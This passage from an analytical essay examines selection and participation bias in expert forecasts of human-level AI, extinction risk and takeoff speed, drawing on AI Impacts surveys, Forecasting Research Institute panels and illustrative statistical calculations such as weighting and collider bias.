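People have volunteered estimates of extinction risk as well as dates. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda put it at 10 percent or more. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a median of 10 percent and an average of 18 percent. The survey question also covered permanent, severe loss of human power, so answers about extinction alone might have been lower.

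Palisade says its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had filmed 22 interviews and so far published 12. Very few collections of public forecasts include such a clear account of how people came to be included.

Volunteered forecasts could also differ from surveyed ones because people exaggerate in public. Grilo tried to test this by offering to bet 10,000 dollars that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. He messaged some prominent people worried about AI to suggest similar bets, but none had accepted. He thought the most likely reason was that people "do not actually believe in short AI timelines".

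There are other good reasons to refuse the bet. A commenter pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would be dead by the time they won. The bet also favours Grilo against anyone whose median is later than 2028. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are later than that even for AGI, so refusing would be consistent with their published forecasts.

### A fair comparison

To measure selection bias, researchers would have to ask people who have published forecasts and people who haven't about the same milestone, in the same month and with the same wording. Each person should give several points on a probability distribution, including the chance that the milestone is never reached, because "by 2030" alone could mean a median, a most likely year or a near certainty. Both groups should come from the same population, so that Amodei's forecast is compared with those of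 other people at leading laboratories, and a professor's with those of other professors.

The simplest way to do this is within a single survey, by asking respondents whether they have ever published a forecast. It would need to be large. Suppose that 5 percent of the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey had published one, which is 79 people, and that forecasts varied as much as in the invented field, with a standard deviation of 20.5 years. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' averages would be about

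1.96 × 20.5 × √(1/79 + 1/1,501) ≈ 4.6 years

The MIRI collection has only 41 statements since 2000, spread over four professions. A sample of that size could detect a ten-year gap, but it could easily miss a three-year gap.

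## How far do the surveys have a selection problem of their own?

Surveys can also misrepresent the field through participation bias, because the experts who answer may hold different views from those who ignore the invitation. If surveys and public statements both over-represent people who expect AI soon, the gap between them will understate how far public forecasts are from the views of the whole field.

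The 2023 AI Impacts survey is the most useful to examine because Grace and colleagues looked for participation bias and published what they found.

### From 20,066 addresses to 2,778 replies

The 2023 survey's sampling frame, the list from which it drew the people it invited, covered everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people invited, 3,270 opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question, which is 15 percent of those with working addresses.

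The researchers tried to attract people who had no special interest in the subject. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also ran two pilots, each with 5 percent of the addresses, and offered one group $50 or an equivalent charity donation for a roughly 16-minute survey and the other group nothing. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They also sent at least four reminders.

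Paying respondents could reduce bias as well as increase the number of replies. People who love arguing about AGI may answer for free, but $50 may also persuade people who find the subject tedious.

A response rate of 15 percent is not unusual for a survey this large. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. Other surveys of that size could be biased too, so a normal response rate is only mildly reassuring.

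The choice of venues seems to matter little for HLMI. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the HLMI dates from authors at those two conferences differed from everyone else's by only about three months. But their dates for automating every occupation differed by about six years. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Toby Walsh's 2017 survey found medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for robotics experts, very close to the 2016 result for machine-learning authors. None of these samples would include many people who work on advanced systems but don't publish.

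### Who answered?

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, citations, the year they began a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

The largest difference was for industry researchers, who were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66 percent as common, though they made up only about a tenth of each group. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

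These differences may look large, but their effect on the average forecast is probably small. Suppose that 30 percent of non-respondents work in industry. Then about 18.3 percent of respondents do, and about 28.2 percent of everyone contacted. If industry researchers expect HLMI ten years earlier than the rest, the error in the survey's average is

(0.282 − 0.183) × 10 ≈ 1 year

The survey would put HLMI about a year too late. The ten-year gap is hypothetical and may be too large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at the five leading AI companies it lists, so these comparisons could hide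 a difference between those companies and the rest of industry.

Survey respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up 624 of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, or 39 percent. If they were 84 percent as likely to respond as average, their true share of the field would be about 46 percent, and weighting them at that share would make the average forecast about 0.8 years earlier. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper gives the 84 percent for people in Asia, who are not exactly the same group as people who studied there.

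The effect of highly cited researchers' lower response rate is harder to assess. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between citations and forecast HLMI dates, but they divided respondents into four groups of only 53 to 63 people. If forecasts vary as much as in the invented field of 1,000 experts, a comparison of two such groups could miss a difference of seven years. Even so, if people with 1,000 citations were a fifth of the field and expected HLMI seven years earlier or later than everyone else, their lower response rate would move the average forecast by less than half a year.

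An earlier survey had a similar imbalance. In 2019, 20 percent of the machine-learning researchers invited to take part in *Forecasting AI Progress* responded. They were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had lower h-indexes, which measure how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. Surveys of published authors may therefore regularly underrepresent industry and the field's best-known researchers, the people readers are most likely to encounter in public debate.

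### Why a matched sample can still be biased

Correcting all these imbalances could still give the wrong answer. Suppose that in both industry and academia, half of researchers expect HLMI in 10 years and half expect it in 40, so the average forecast is 25 years. Suppose also that in both groups, 20 percent of those who expect HLMI soon answer the survey, but only 10 percent of the others do.

The response rate is then 15 percent, as in the real survey. Two-thirds of the respondents expect HLMI in 10 years, so their average forecast is 20 years, five years too early. People in industry and academia responded at the same rate, so each group's share of the sample is correct. Comparing jobs, or any other trait unrelated to opinion, would therefore not reveal the bias.

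*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also acknowledges that nonresponse could have biased its 2016 survey. Its researchers compared 406 respondents with 399 nonrespondents and ruled out a large bias from the demographic traits they measured, but not from other differences. They had worried in particular that people with strong views would be more likely to answer. If people at both extremes were more likely to answer, the survey would exaggerate how much the field disagrees.

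A low response rate leaves room for much larger errors, though it doesn't create this bias by itself, since only the ratio between the groups' rates matters. At a 15 percent response rate, every respondent could come from the early group, which would make the average 15 years too early. If 90 percent had answered, at least 80 percent of the late group would have to have answered, so the error could not exceed 1.7 years.

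Nobody knows the real ratio. It is probably closer to one than the ratio for public statements, but the demographic comparison can't show how close.

### Does the defence apply to dates?

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, defended its methods in the 2025 AI Impacts FAQ. Critics mainly suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to take part, which would have inflated the estimates of extinction risk. Her replies are therefore mostly about risk, and some apply less well to timelines.

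One reply is that very few people quit the survey partway. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculated what would happen if the 5 percent least worried about extinction had left early and another 5 percent had skipped the question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the answers received, which, like the reported median, is 5 percent.

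Respondents who quit early could not have distorted the dates much either, but the median date is more sensitive to them than the median risk. Many people evidently gave exactly 5 percent for extinction, so shifting the midpoint a few places along the ranked answers doesn't change the median. Forecasts of HLMI are spread over decades, so a similar shift would probably change the year. The argument that early quitting had little effect is also weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73 percent of respondents finished.

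Grace also points out that the invitation didn't mention risk. People who opened the survey and left without answering could see only three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. People are therefore unlikely to have taken part, or refused, because of the questions about extinction. The questions about timelines were easier to anticipate, since the invitation's phrase "the future of AI progress" describes them fairly well. A researcher who thinks such forecasts are silly could have decided from the invitation alone not to take part.

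Some recipients could have guessed more from the names and affiliations in the email, or from its links to earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace tried different combinations of logos, including those of AI Impacts and MIRI. Each combination had a response rate of 8 or 9 percent before the later reminders, so logos of organisations known for worrying about AI didn't seem to attract or repel many people. She varied other parts of the invitation at the same time and doesn't claim this was a careful experiment.

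Her best evidence is that respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put the median chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 5 percent, the same as respondents overall. People rarely spend 16 minutes on a survey to promote a cause they have barely considered, so people committed to worrying about AI can't have produced this group's median.

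One of the paper's tables seems to contradict this. In it, 71 percent of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. But another table gives a median of only 5 percent for those who had thought more, and the two tables can't both be right if they divide respondents in the same way. The second fits better with answers to the separate extinction questions, where the median was 9 percent among those who had thought more and 5 percent among those who had thought less.

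Grace applies this test to risk but not to timelines. A cruder check for timelines uses the 7.6 percent of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If they expected it 15 years earlier than everyone else, removing them would move the average by only about 1.1 years, so such enthusiasts can't have distorted it much. But people who aren't enthusiasts can also be more or less willing to take a survey. On the similar question about social effects, about 40 percent of respondents chose one of the top two answers, the lower of which was having thought enough to have views of their own.

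People who studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Their low response rate would therefore bias the survey toward later timelines and lower risk estimates, the opposite of what the critics suspected.

There is very little evidence about why people refuse. In 2024, the survey team gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve used it, although the survey has contacted tens of thousands of people over the years. Two said they feared the consequences of such research, including support for slowing AI down and too much attention to long-term risks. Others said they had no time, but Grace notes that a busy person might have found the time if they had been more worried.

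Grace accepts that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

### Surveys with weaker checks

The latest AI Impacts survey had a lower response rate than the 2023 one. According to Portfolio, its organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10 percent. If the 19,874 includes addresses that didn't work, the comparable figure for 2023 is 14 percent. The organisers then removed replies from people they had invited by mistake, almost a quarter of the total, which left 1,580. Removing them improves the sample but leaves the response rate among the intended participants uncertain.

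Grace compares the 2023 survey favourably with a larger one by O'Donovan and colleagues, published in 2025. By her account, only 4 percent of the people contacted responded, the researchers chose the population themselves in a way outsiders couldn't check, and they excluded 20 percent of completed surveys. They also didn't appear to report any attempt to measure non-response bias. Grace is a competitor, but if her description is accurate, the larger sample is no reason to trust the survey more.

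Small surveys can have the same problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had 111 participants and an estimated response rate of 10 percent. The rate is an estimate because some people heard about the survey other than by email, and nobody knows how many of them chose not to take it. Only 87 participants reached the final third. The paper lists self-selection among its limitations.

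An older survey shows how unequal response rates can change a result. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

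The response rate was 65 percent for the AGI conferences but only 10 percent for the Greek association. As a result, AGI participants made up 42 percent of respondents, though they were only 20 percent of the people invited. Their median forecast was 2040, the same as the whole survey's, although the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The average forecast for all respondents was 2081, but it would have been about 2087 if each group had been weighted by the number of people invited.

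The higher rates may partly reflect familiarity with the people asking. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, while many of the Greek researchers had probably never heard of them. They also told the most-cited authors in their letter that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, which may have discouraged people who thought superintelligence was a foolish idea from replying.

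Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to respond because of his opinions, writing that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and calling discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. To find out whether other non-respondents agreed with him, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. Two were from the group of most-cited authors and expected human-level AI much earlier than that group's median. The third, from the philosophy conference, expected it later than the median but earlier than the average.

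Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, though they admitted that their sample was too small for confidence. Even a larger sample of reluctant respondents might not represent the 25 people who still refused, who are the most likely to resemble Dreyfus.

Sceptics who did answer could also drop out of the published figures. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, seven respondents said there would never be a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, and 28, about one in six, said there would never be a 90 percent chance. Müller and Bostrom reported these answers separately and left them out of the averages, which made the group look more confident that AI would arrive. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues counted "never" as 100 million years, so those answers still affected the combined forecast.

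The table shows response rates for the surveys that drew on a defined list of people. The most recent of these surveys had the lowest rates.

| Year of survey | People invited | Response rate | Evidence about non-respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Conference participants, Greek AI researchers, 100 most-cited authors | 31% | 3 of 28 answered after personal emails |
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 21% | Demographic comparison |
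| 2019 | Authors at two conferences | 20% | Demographic comparison |
| 2022 | Random half of authors at two conferences | 17% | Few details |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 15% | Demographic comparison |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 10% | 12 people gave reasons for refusing |

### When the organisers choose the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute instead assembled a panel of more than 300 prominent people. The institute can follow the same people over time, so a change in its results is less likely to come from a change in who answered. It also asks for detailed reasons, which is hard to do in a short survey of thousands of people.

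However, panel members agree to answer questions every month for three years. Somebody who considers AI forecasting a waste of time may complete one paid survey but is unlikely to make that commitment. The organisers' choices also affect who is on the panel. It has 119 policy specialists and 76 computer scientists, but these numbers don't indicate the relative sizes of the two professions. Since the two groups' forecasts are so similar, changing the balance would probably have little effect on the median. The effect could be larger if, within each group, people interested in AI forecasting are more likely to join, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal this.

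Surveys of AI safety leaders are even more selective. Before a private summit in February 2026, 59 people working on AI safety and other existential risks agreed to publish their answers. Their median for AI that could do more than 90 percent of today's jobs was 2033, and all their answers fell between 2027 and 2045. The sample included only people who had built a career around such risks, received an invitation, attended, answered and agreed to publication. Researchers who worry about AI's present-day harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would probably not have been there.

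Those answers could still be a good guide to what the summit's guests believed. One critic estimated that the guests represented only about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and others named groups they thought were missing, such as academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. If these critics were right, the narrow range of dates may be due as much to who was invited as to agreement among safety researchers.

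### Wording can matter more than who answers

The demographic imbalances in the 2023 survey seem to shift its HLMI forecast by only a year or two, while its two wordings of the HLMI question produced results 17 years apart. Respondents estimated either how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, or the chance that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

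Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so a difference in opinion between the groups is very unlikely to explain the result. The same pattern had appeared in 2016. To produce a single forecast, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves from both groups, which gave 24 years. This figure combines answers to two wordings, and nobody has shown that it reflects what respondents believe better than the forecast from either wording alone.

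In the invented field where half the researchers expect HLMI in 10 years and half in 40, a survey that reached only the early half would still be wrong by only 15 years. The error could be larger in a field with more extreme views, but selection would have to be very strong to match the effect of the wording.

The gap between HLMI and the automation of every occupation is even larger, and its cause is less clear. Before answering the occupation question, respondents considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would be able to do. Thinking about a difficult job may have made full automation seem further away. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which could also have made the HLMI dates earlier.

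These forecasts are not very consistent with each other. In 2023, the combined forecasts put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do those jobs. As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked how far respondents' own areas of AI had come towards human-level performance during their careers, and assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, quite close to the HLMI forecast, but it covered separate areas of AI rather than everything a person can do.

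Wording affects the comparison with public forecasts because people who volunteer a timeline usually name a year, which is what the first version of the HLMI question asks for. In the 2023 survey, that version gave 2040, compared with 2047 for the combined forecast and 2057 for the version with fixed years. A public prediction of HLMI in 2035 would therefore be 5, 12 or 22 years earlier than the researchers' forecast, depending on which figure is used.

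## Does selection work differently for views on takeoff speed?

Forming an opinion about takeoff speed is harder than naming a year for human-level AI, because it requires judging how much faster research would go if AI did it, and whether a shortage of chips or slow experiments would hold it back. Far fewer experts have probably worked this out than have a rough timeline, and a few authors supply most of the published estimates.

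### A few authors and several definitions

As Field and colleagues summarise it, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines an intelligence explosion as what happens when investing in better thinking makes further investments produce returns faster. He has long argued that this could be sudden. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 for what he called a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

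Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, guessed in 2025 that automating AI research had about a 60 percent chance of squeezing more than three years of AI progress into one, but only a 20 percent chance of squeezing in more than ten. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, described a much faster change, from superhuman programming to superintelligence in about a year.

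Labels for takeoff speed can mislead readers. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, but his definition requires the world economy to grow by about 19 percent a year for four years, when 3 percent is normal. A reader who knows only the label could easily imagine much more gradual change.

Other researchers build on the same small body of work. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites at least four Forethought texts, along with the takeoff forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*. Field and colleagues took their term for AI that automates AI research from Daniel Eth, who has written on the subject with Davidson. When so few people publish estimates, one person's decision whether to publish can change the apparent balance of opinion. If three of five visible authors expect a fast takeoff and one of those three stops writing, the share of visible authors who expect one falls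 from 60 to 50 percent.

Experts can also expect the same future and disagree about whether it counts as a fast takeoff. Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2032 and makes software progress ten times faster within two years. Factories, clinical trials and regulators still work at their usual pace, and the economy grows by 5 percent a year. Someone who defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress in a few months would say one had happened, but by Christiano's economic measure, takeoff would not have started.

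### What "even chance" conceals

The broadest evidence comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues. Some respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress would speed up, including progress in AI, and could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "about even chance" (41 to 60 percent) of being broadly correct.

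That median makes researchers sound more balanced than they were. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the answers were:

| Is the argument broadly correct? | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

So 47 percent thought the argument was probably wrong and 29 percent thought it was probably right. The median was "about even chance" only because 53 percent chose that answer or a higher one. With 299 respondents, the margin of error on that figure is nearly six points, so a different random sample could easily have had a median of "unlikely".

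Other respondents gave a median chance of 20 percent for a dramatic speed-up in global technology within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They gave a median of only 10 percent for vastly superhuman machines by then, even though machines could qualify by being vastly cheaper than people instead of vastly more capable.

The 20 percent is roughly consistent with the "even chance". If a speed-up that hasn't started yet is equally likely to start in any year, a 20 percent chance within two years implies this chance within five:

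1 − 0.8^(5/2) ≈ 43 percent

The medians for takeoff hardly changed in the seven years after 2016. Only the median chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years of HLMI moved, rising from 50 to 60 percent. Over the same period, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Researchers seem to have become much more confident that AI would arrive soon without changing their minds about what would follow. If warnings of a sudden takeoff became more common in those years, a change in who was speaking would explain the increase better than a change in the field's opinion.

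### Interviews with people interested in the subject

Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees were much more comfortable with the idea. All but two were willing to discuss, or at least speculate about, an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, though they disagreed about when it would happen and how fast. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

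The interviewers looked for people who had thought about the subject. They found seven through searches for papers on phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. These suggestions probably widened the range of opinion, but a sample chosen this way can't show how common each opinion is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and those who thought the idea was silly had little reason to accept.

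Two earlier interview studies on automating AI research were smaller, with eight researchers in one and five in the other. Even if nobody took part twice, the three studies covered only 38 people.

### What did the "23 percent" mean?

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 to its expert panel. The panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The average prediction was 23 percent for the rapid scenario and 28 percent for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chances that the average expert gave each scenario.

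Two people with very different views could both answer 23 percent. One might be sure that AI's progress will be ambiguous, with 23 percent of panellists calling it rapid. The other might see a 23 percent chance of progress so dramatic that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77 percent chance that nobody does. The second person could also reasonably answer zero, since they think that is the most likely result.

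The institute accepted the criticism. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* that partly credits a user called titotal, the institute now says the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to consider the rapid scenario the closest match.

Another complaint was that the slow scenario was already ambitious, with AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Anyone who expected less had no lower option. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" included slower outcomes, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

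The scenarios describe how capable AI will be in 2030, so even with the wording corrected, the answers aren't forecasts of takeoff speed. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence a month later should choose the slow scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about AI's importance by 2040 has the same problem. The average expert gave an 11 percent chance that AI's effect would be comparable to the rise of humans, but someone could give a low answer because they expect a slow takeoff or because they expect a fast one after 2040.

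### A year's progress in five weeks

In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, Davidson, Eth and 19 others argue for taking a fast takeoff seriously. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can almost immediately start using an improved system to develop its successor, whereas new chips take years to design and make.

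The authors estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. The AI researchers would then build better AI, which would do still more research.

Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly the easy discoveries run out. The authors measure this with a number, r, called the returns to research effort. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of the total research effort to date doubles software efficiency r times. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes

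2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer and progress fades. With r at 1, the pace is constant.

The authors cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and the eleventh takes about 31 percent as long as the first. If r is 1.9, each doubling takes 28 percent less time than the last, and the eleventh takes about 4 percent as long as the first. Two experts who accept the same range can therefore disagree greatly about how abrupt the takeoff will be.

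The authors calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed within this range and nothing else got in the way. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They list possible obstacles, including limited computing power for experiments, a shortage of data, and tasks that AI can't easily take over. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. If every improvement required a new training run of that length, there could be at most four a year, however capable the AI researchers were. But companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

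The paper's 22 authors call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. Someone who gives an explosion a 15 percent chance could agree with all of this, so being an author doesn't show how likely any of them thinks an explosion is. Davidson and Eth helped write the paper, so it isn't independent support for their earlier work.

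### Do believers in a sudden takeoff keep quiet?

The commenter who suggested in 2019 that some AI safety researchers were hiding their views was referring to people who expected both short timelines and a sudden takeoff. Some people with alarming views on takeoff do speak publicly, including Yudkowsky and the *AI 2027* group, but they are too few to rule out a larger number who stay quiet.

The AI Impacts survey allows a better test. If the 29 percent of researchers who find the explosion argument likely spoke as often as everyone else, they would make up 29 percent of the researchers who discuss takeoff publicly, and less if they spoke less often. To make up half, they would have to speak about 2.4 times as often as the rest. There doesn't seem to be a count of researchers' public views to compare with these figures. But most of the best-known writers on takeoff think a fast one is likely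 or at least plausible, so for AI researchers as a whole, the evidence leans against the 2019 suggestion.

Prominent views may also be less extreme than they sound. Davidson and Houlden put a 20 percent chance on more than ten years of AI progress happening in one year. The median surveyed researcher gave the same chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology within two years of HLMI. The two figures measure different things, but comparing them gives no sign that Davidson's published view is far outside the mainstream.

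The suggestion is more plausible for staff at the leading laboratories. In anonymous interviews by Field and colleagues, they were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were. One laboratory scientist defended the word "singularity" and said that people mock it, which is some evidence that the subject can be embarrassing.

These staff also have information that researchers need to estimate r well, including how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Much of it is unavailable to outsiders. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use. The people with the best evidence about takeoff may therefore be the least free to explain their views, while outsiders can publish estimates based on much less evidence.

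Some researchers who said nothing about sudden takeoff may not have believed in it. According to 董, Hinton remarked that frontier researchers had recently changed their minds about it. If Hinton is right, many of those who were silent in 2019 didn't expect it at the time.

### How selection can link two unrelated views

If experts' views on timelines and takeoff speed both affect whether they speak publicly, the two views can look related among those who speak even if they are unrelated among experts as a whole. In a hypothetical group of 4,000 experts, half expect short timelines and half expect long ones. Half of each group expects a fast takeoff and the other half a slow one, so the two views are unrelated.

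Now suppose that 10 percent of experts with at least one alarming view speak publicly, and 1 percent of those with none do. Half of the short-timeline speakers expect a fast takeoff, compared with 91 percent of the long-timeline speakers. The long-timeline figure is higher because experts who expect both a long timeline and a slow takeoff rarely speak, an effect statisticians call collider bias.

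The table compares this with other invented patterns. In the last four rows, the first four columns give the number of people who speak.

| Who speaks most | Short, fast | Short, slow | Long, fast | Long, slow | Short-timeline group expecting fast takeoff | Long-timeline group expecting fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts, including the silent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
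| People with at least one alarming view | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 50% | 91% |
| People with two alarming views | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 91% | 50% |
| Everyone except people with two alarming views | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9% | 50% |
| Each alarming view triples the speaking rate | 90 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 75% |

If only people who hold both alarming views speak often, short timelines and fast takeoff seem to go together. If those people are instead the ones who stay quiet, as the 2019 commenter suspected, short timelines seem to go with slow takeoff. In the last row, selection over-represents both alarming views without creating a false link between them.

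The general rule uses odds. Divide the odds of expecting a fast takeoff among people with short timelines by the same odds among people with long ones. In the whole field, this ratio is 1. Among the speakers, selection multiplies it by

(rate for two alarming views × rate for none) / (rate for short timeline only × rate for fast takeoff only)

If 10 percent of experts speak when at least one of their views is alarming and 1 percent speak otherwise, the result is (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.10), or 0.1. If each alarming view instead triples the 1 percent rate, the result is (0.09 × 0.01) / (0.03 × 0.03), or 1, so the ratio doesn't change.

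Selection can also reverse a real link. People who think AI will soon speed up its own development have a reason to expect both short timelines and a fast takeoff. If two-thirds of the short-timeline group and one-third of the long-timeline group expected a fast takeoff, the true odds ratio would be 4. Selection that multiplied it by 0.1 would reduce it to 0.4. Among those who speak publicly, 67 percent of the short-timeline group would then expect a fast takeoff, compared with 83 percent of the long-timeline group.

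For this reason, guessing an expert's view of takeoff from their timeline is risky if the guess relies on how the two views go together in public debate. AI Impacts has published its respondents' anonymous answers, and it assigned many of the questions at random, so some people probably answered about both HLMI and takeoff. Their answers would be a better guide to the real link, unless the decision to take the survey also depended on both views.

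## Can the bias be corrected using only what has been published?

No calculation on published forecasts alone can correct the bias. In the invented field of 1,000 experts, many different distributions of opinion could have produced the same 42 published forecasts, so an analyst who wants a better estimate of the field's average than 11.2 years has to assume something about the 958 people who said nothing. Depending on the method, the analyst needs to know how often each group speaks, have a theory of why people speak, or guess how opinions are distributed. The analyst can calculate bounds on the average without any of these, but the range between them is usually very wide.

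### Weighting the people who spoke

Inverse probability weighting counts each speaker as one divided by their chance of speaking. One in ten of the 3-year group speaks, so each speaker from that group counts as ten people. Only one in a hundred of the 60-year group speaks, so each of its two speakers counts as a hundred. The weights restore every group to its true size of 200, and the mean is correct again:

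(200 × 3 + 200 × 8 + 200 × 15 + 200 × 30 + 200 × 60) / 1,000 = 23.2 years

Now suppose that nobody in the 60-year group speaks. Weighting the other four groups equally gives a mean of (3 + 8 + 15 + 30) / 4 = 14 years. No weight can account for the missing group, because there is no 60-year forecast to multiply. An analyst could reach the five-group mean of 23.2 years only by luck, by giving the 30-year group too much weight.

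A whole group can stay silent by chance. If each of 200 people has a 1 percent chance of speaking, the chance that none of them does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If one speaks, the weighted mean is 19.1 years, and if three speak, it is 26.5. An analyst's estimate would therefore depend heavily on a couple of people, even if the analyst knew every speaking rate exactly.

In practice, nobody knows what share of the people holding each view speak publicly. To calculate that 1 percent of those who expect AI in 60 years do so, an analyst would need to know how many people expect it then, which is what weighting the published forecasts was supposed to reveal.

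The usual way around this is post-stratification. The analyst divides experts by some public trait, such as their employer, and weights each group of speakers to match the group's true share of the field. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 experts work at companies and 600 at universities, and that company staff tend to expect AI sooner. Of the 42 speakers, 24 work at companies and have a mean forecast of 6.7 years, while 18 work at universities and have a mean of 17.2. Weighting by the true shares gives

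0.4 × 6.7 + 0.6 × 17.2 = 13.0 years

This is 1.8 years more accurate than the unweighted mean but still ten years too early, because at both kinds of employer, people with early forecasts speak more often than their colleagues.

Post-stratification would have worked if speaking had depended only on a person's employer. If 6 percent of company staff and 3 percent of academics had spoken, whatever their views, there would again have been 24 speakers from companies and 18 from universities. Weighting would then have recovered the true mean, apart from chance. The number of speakers from each kind of employer is the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from these counts whether the method has worked.

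The economist Charles Manski's *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* (2016) describes weighting as part of government agencies' standard practice. The agencies assume that nonresponse is random among people with the same recorded traits. The US Census Bureau weighted its vaccination survey this way, and the estimate was still far too high.

### Modelling the decision to speak

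In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a model for selection that depends on things the analyst can't observe. It uses two equations, one for a person's view and one for whether they speak:

forecast = average for people with the same traits + u

a person speaks if (effect of traits + effect of outside encouragement + v) is above zero

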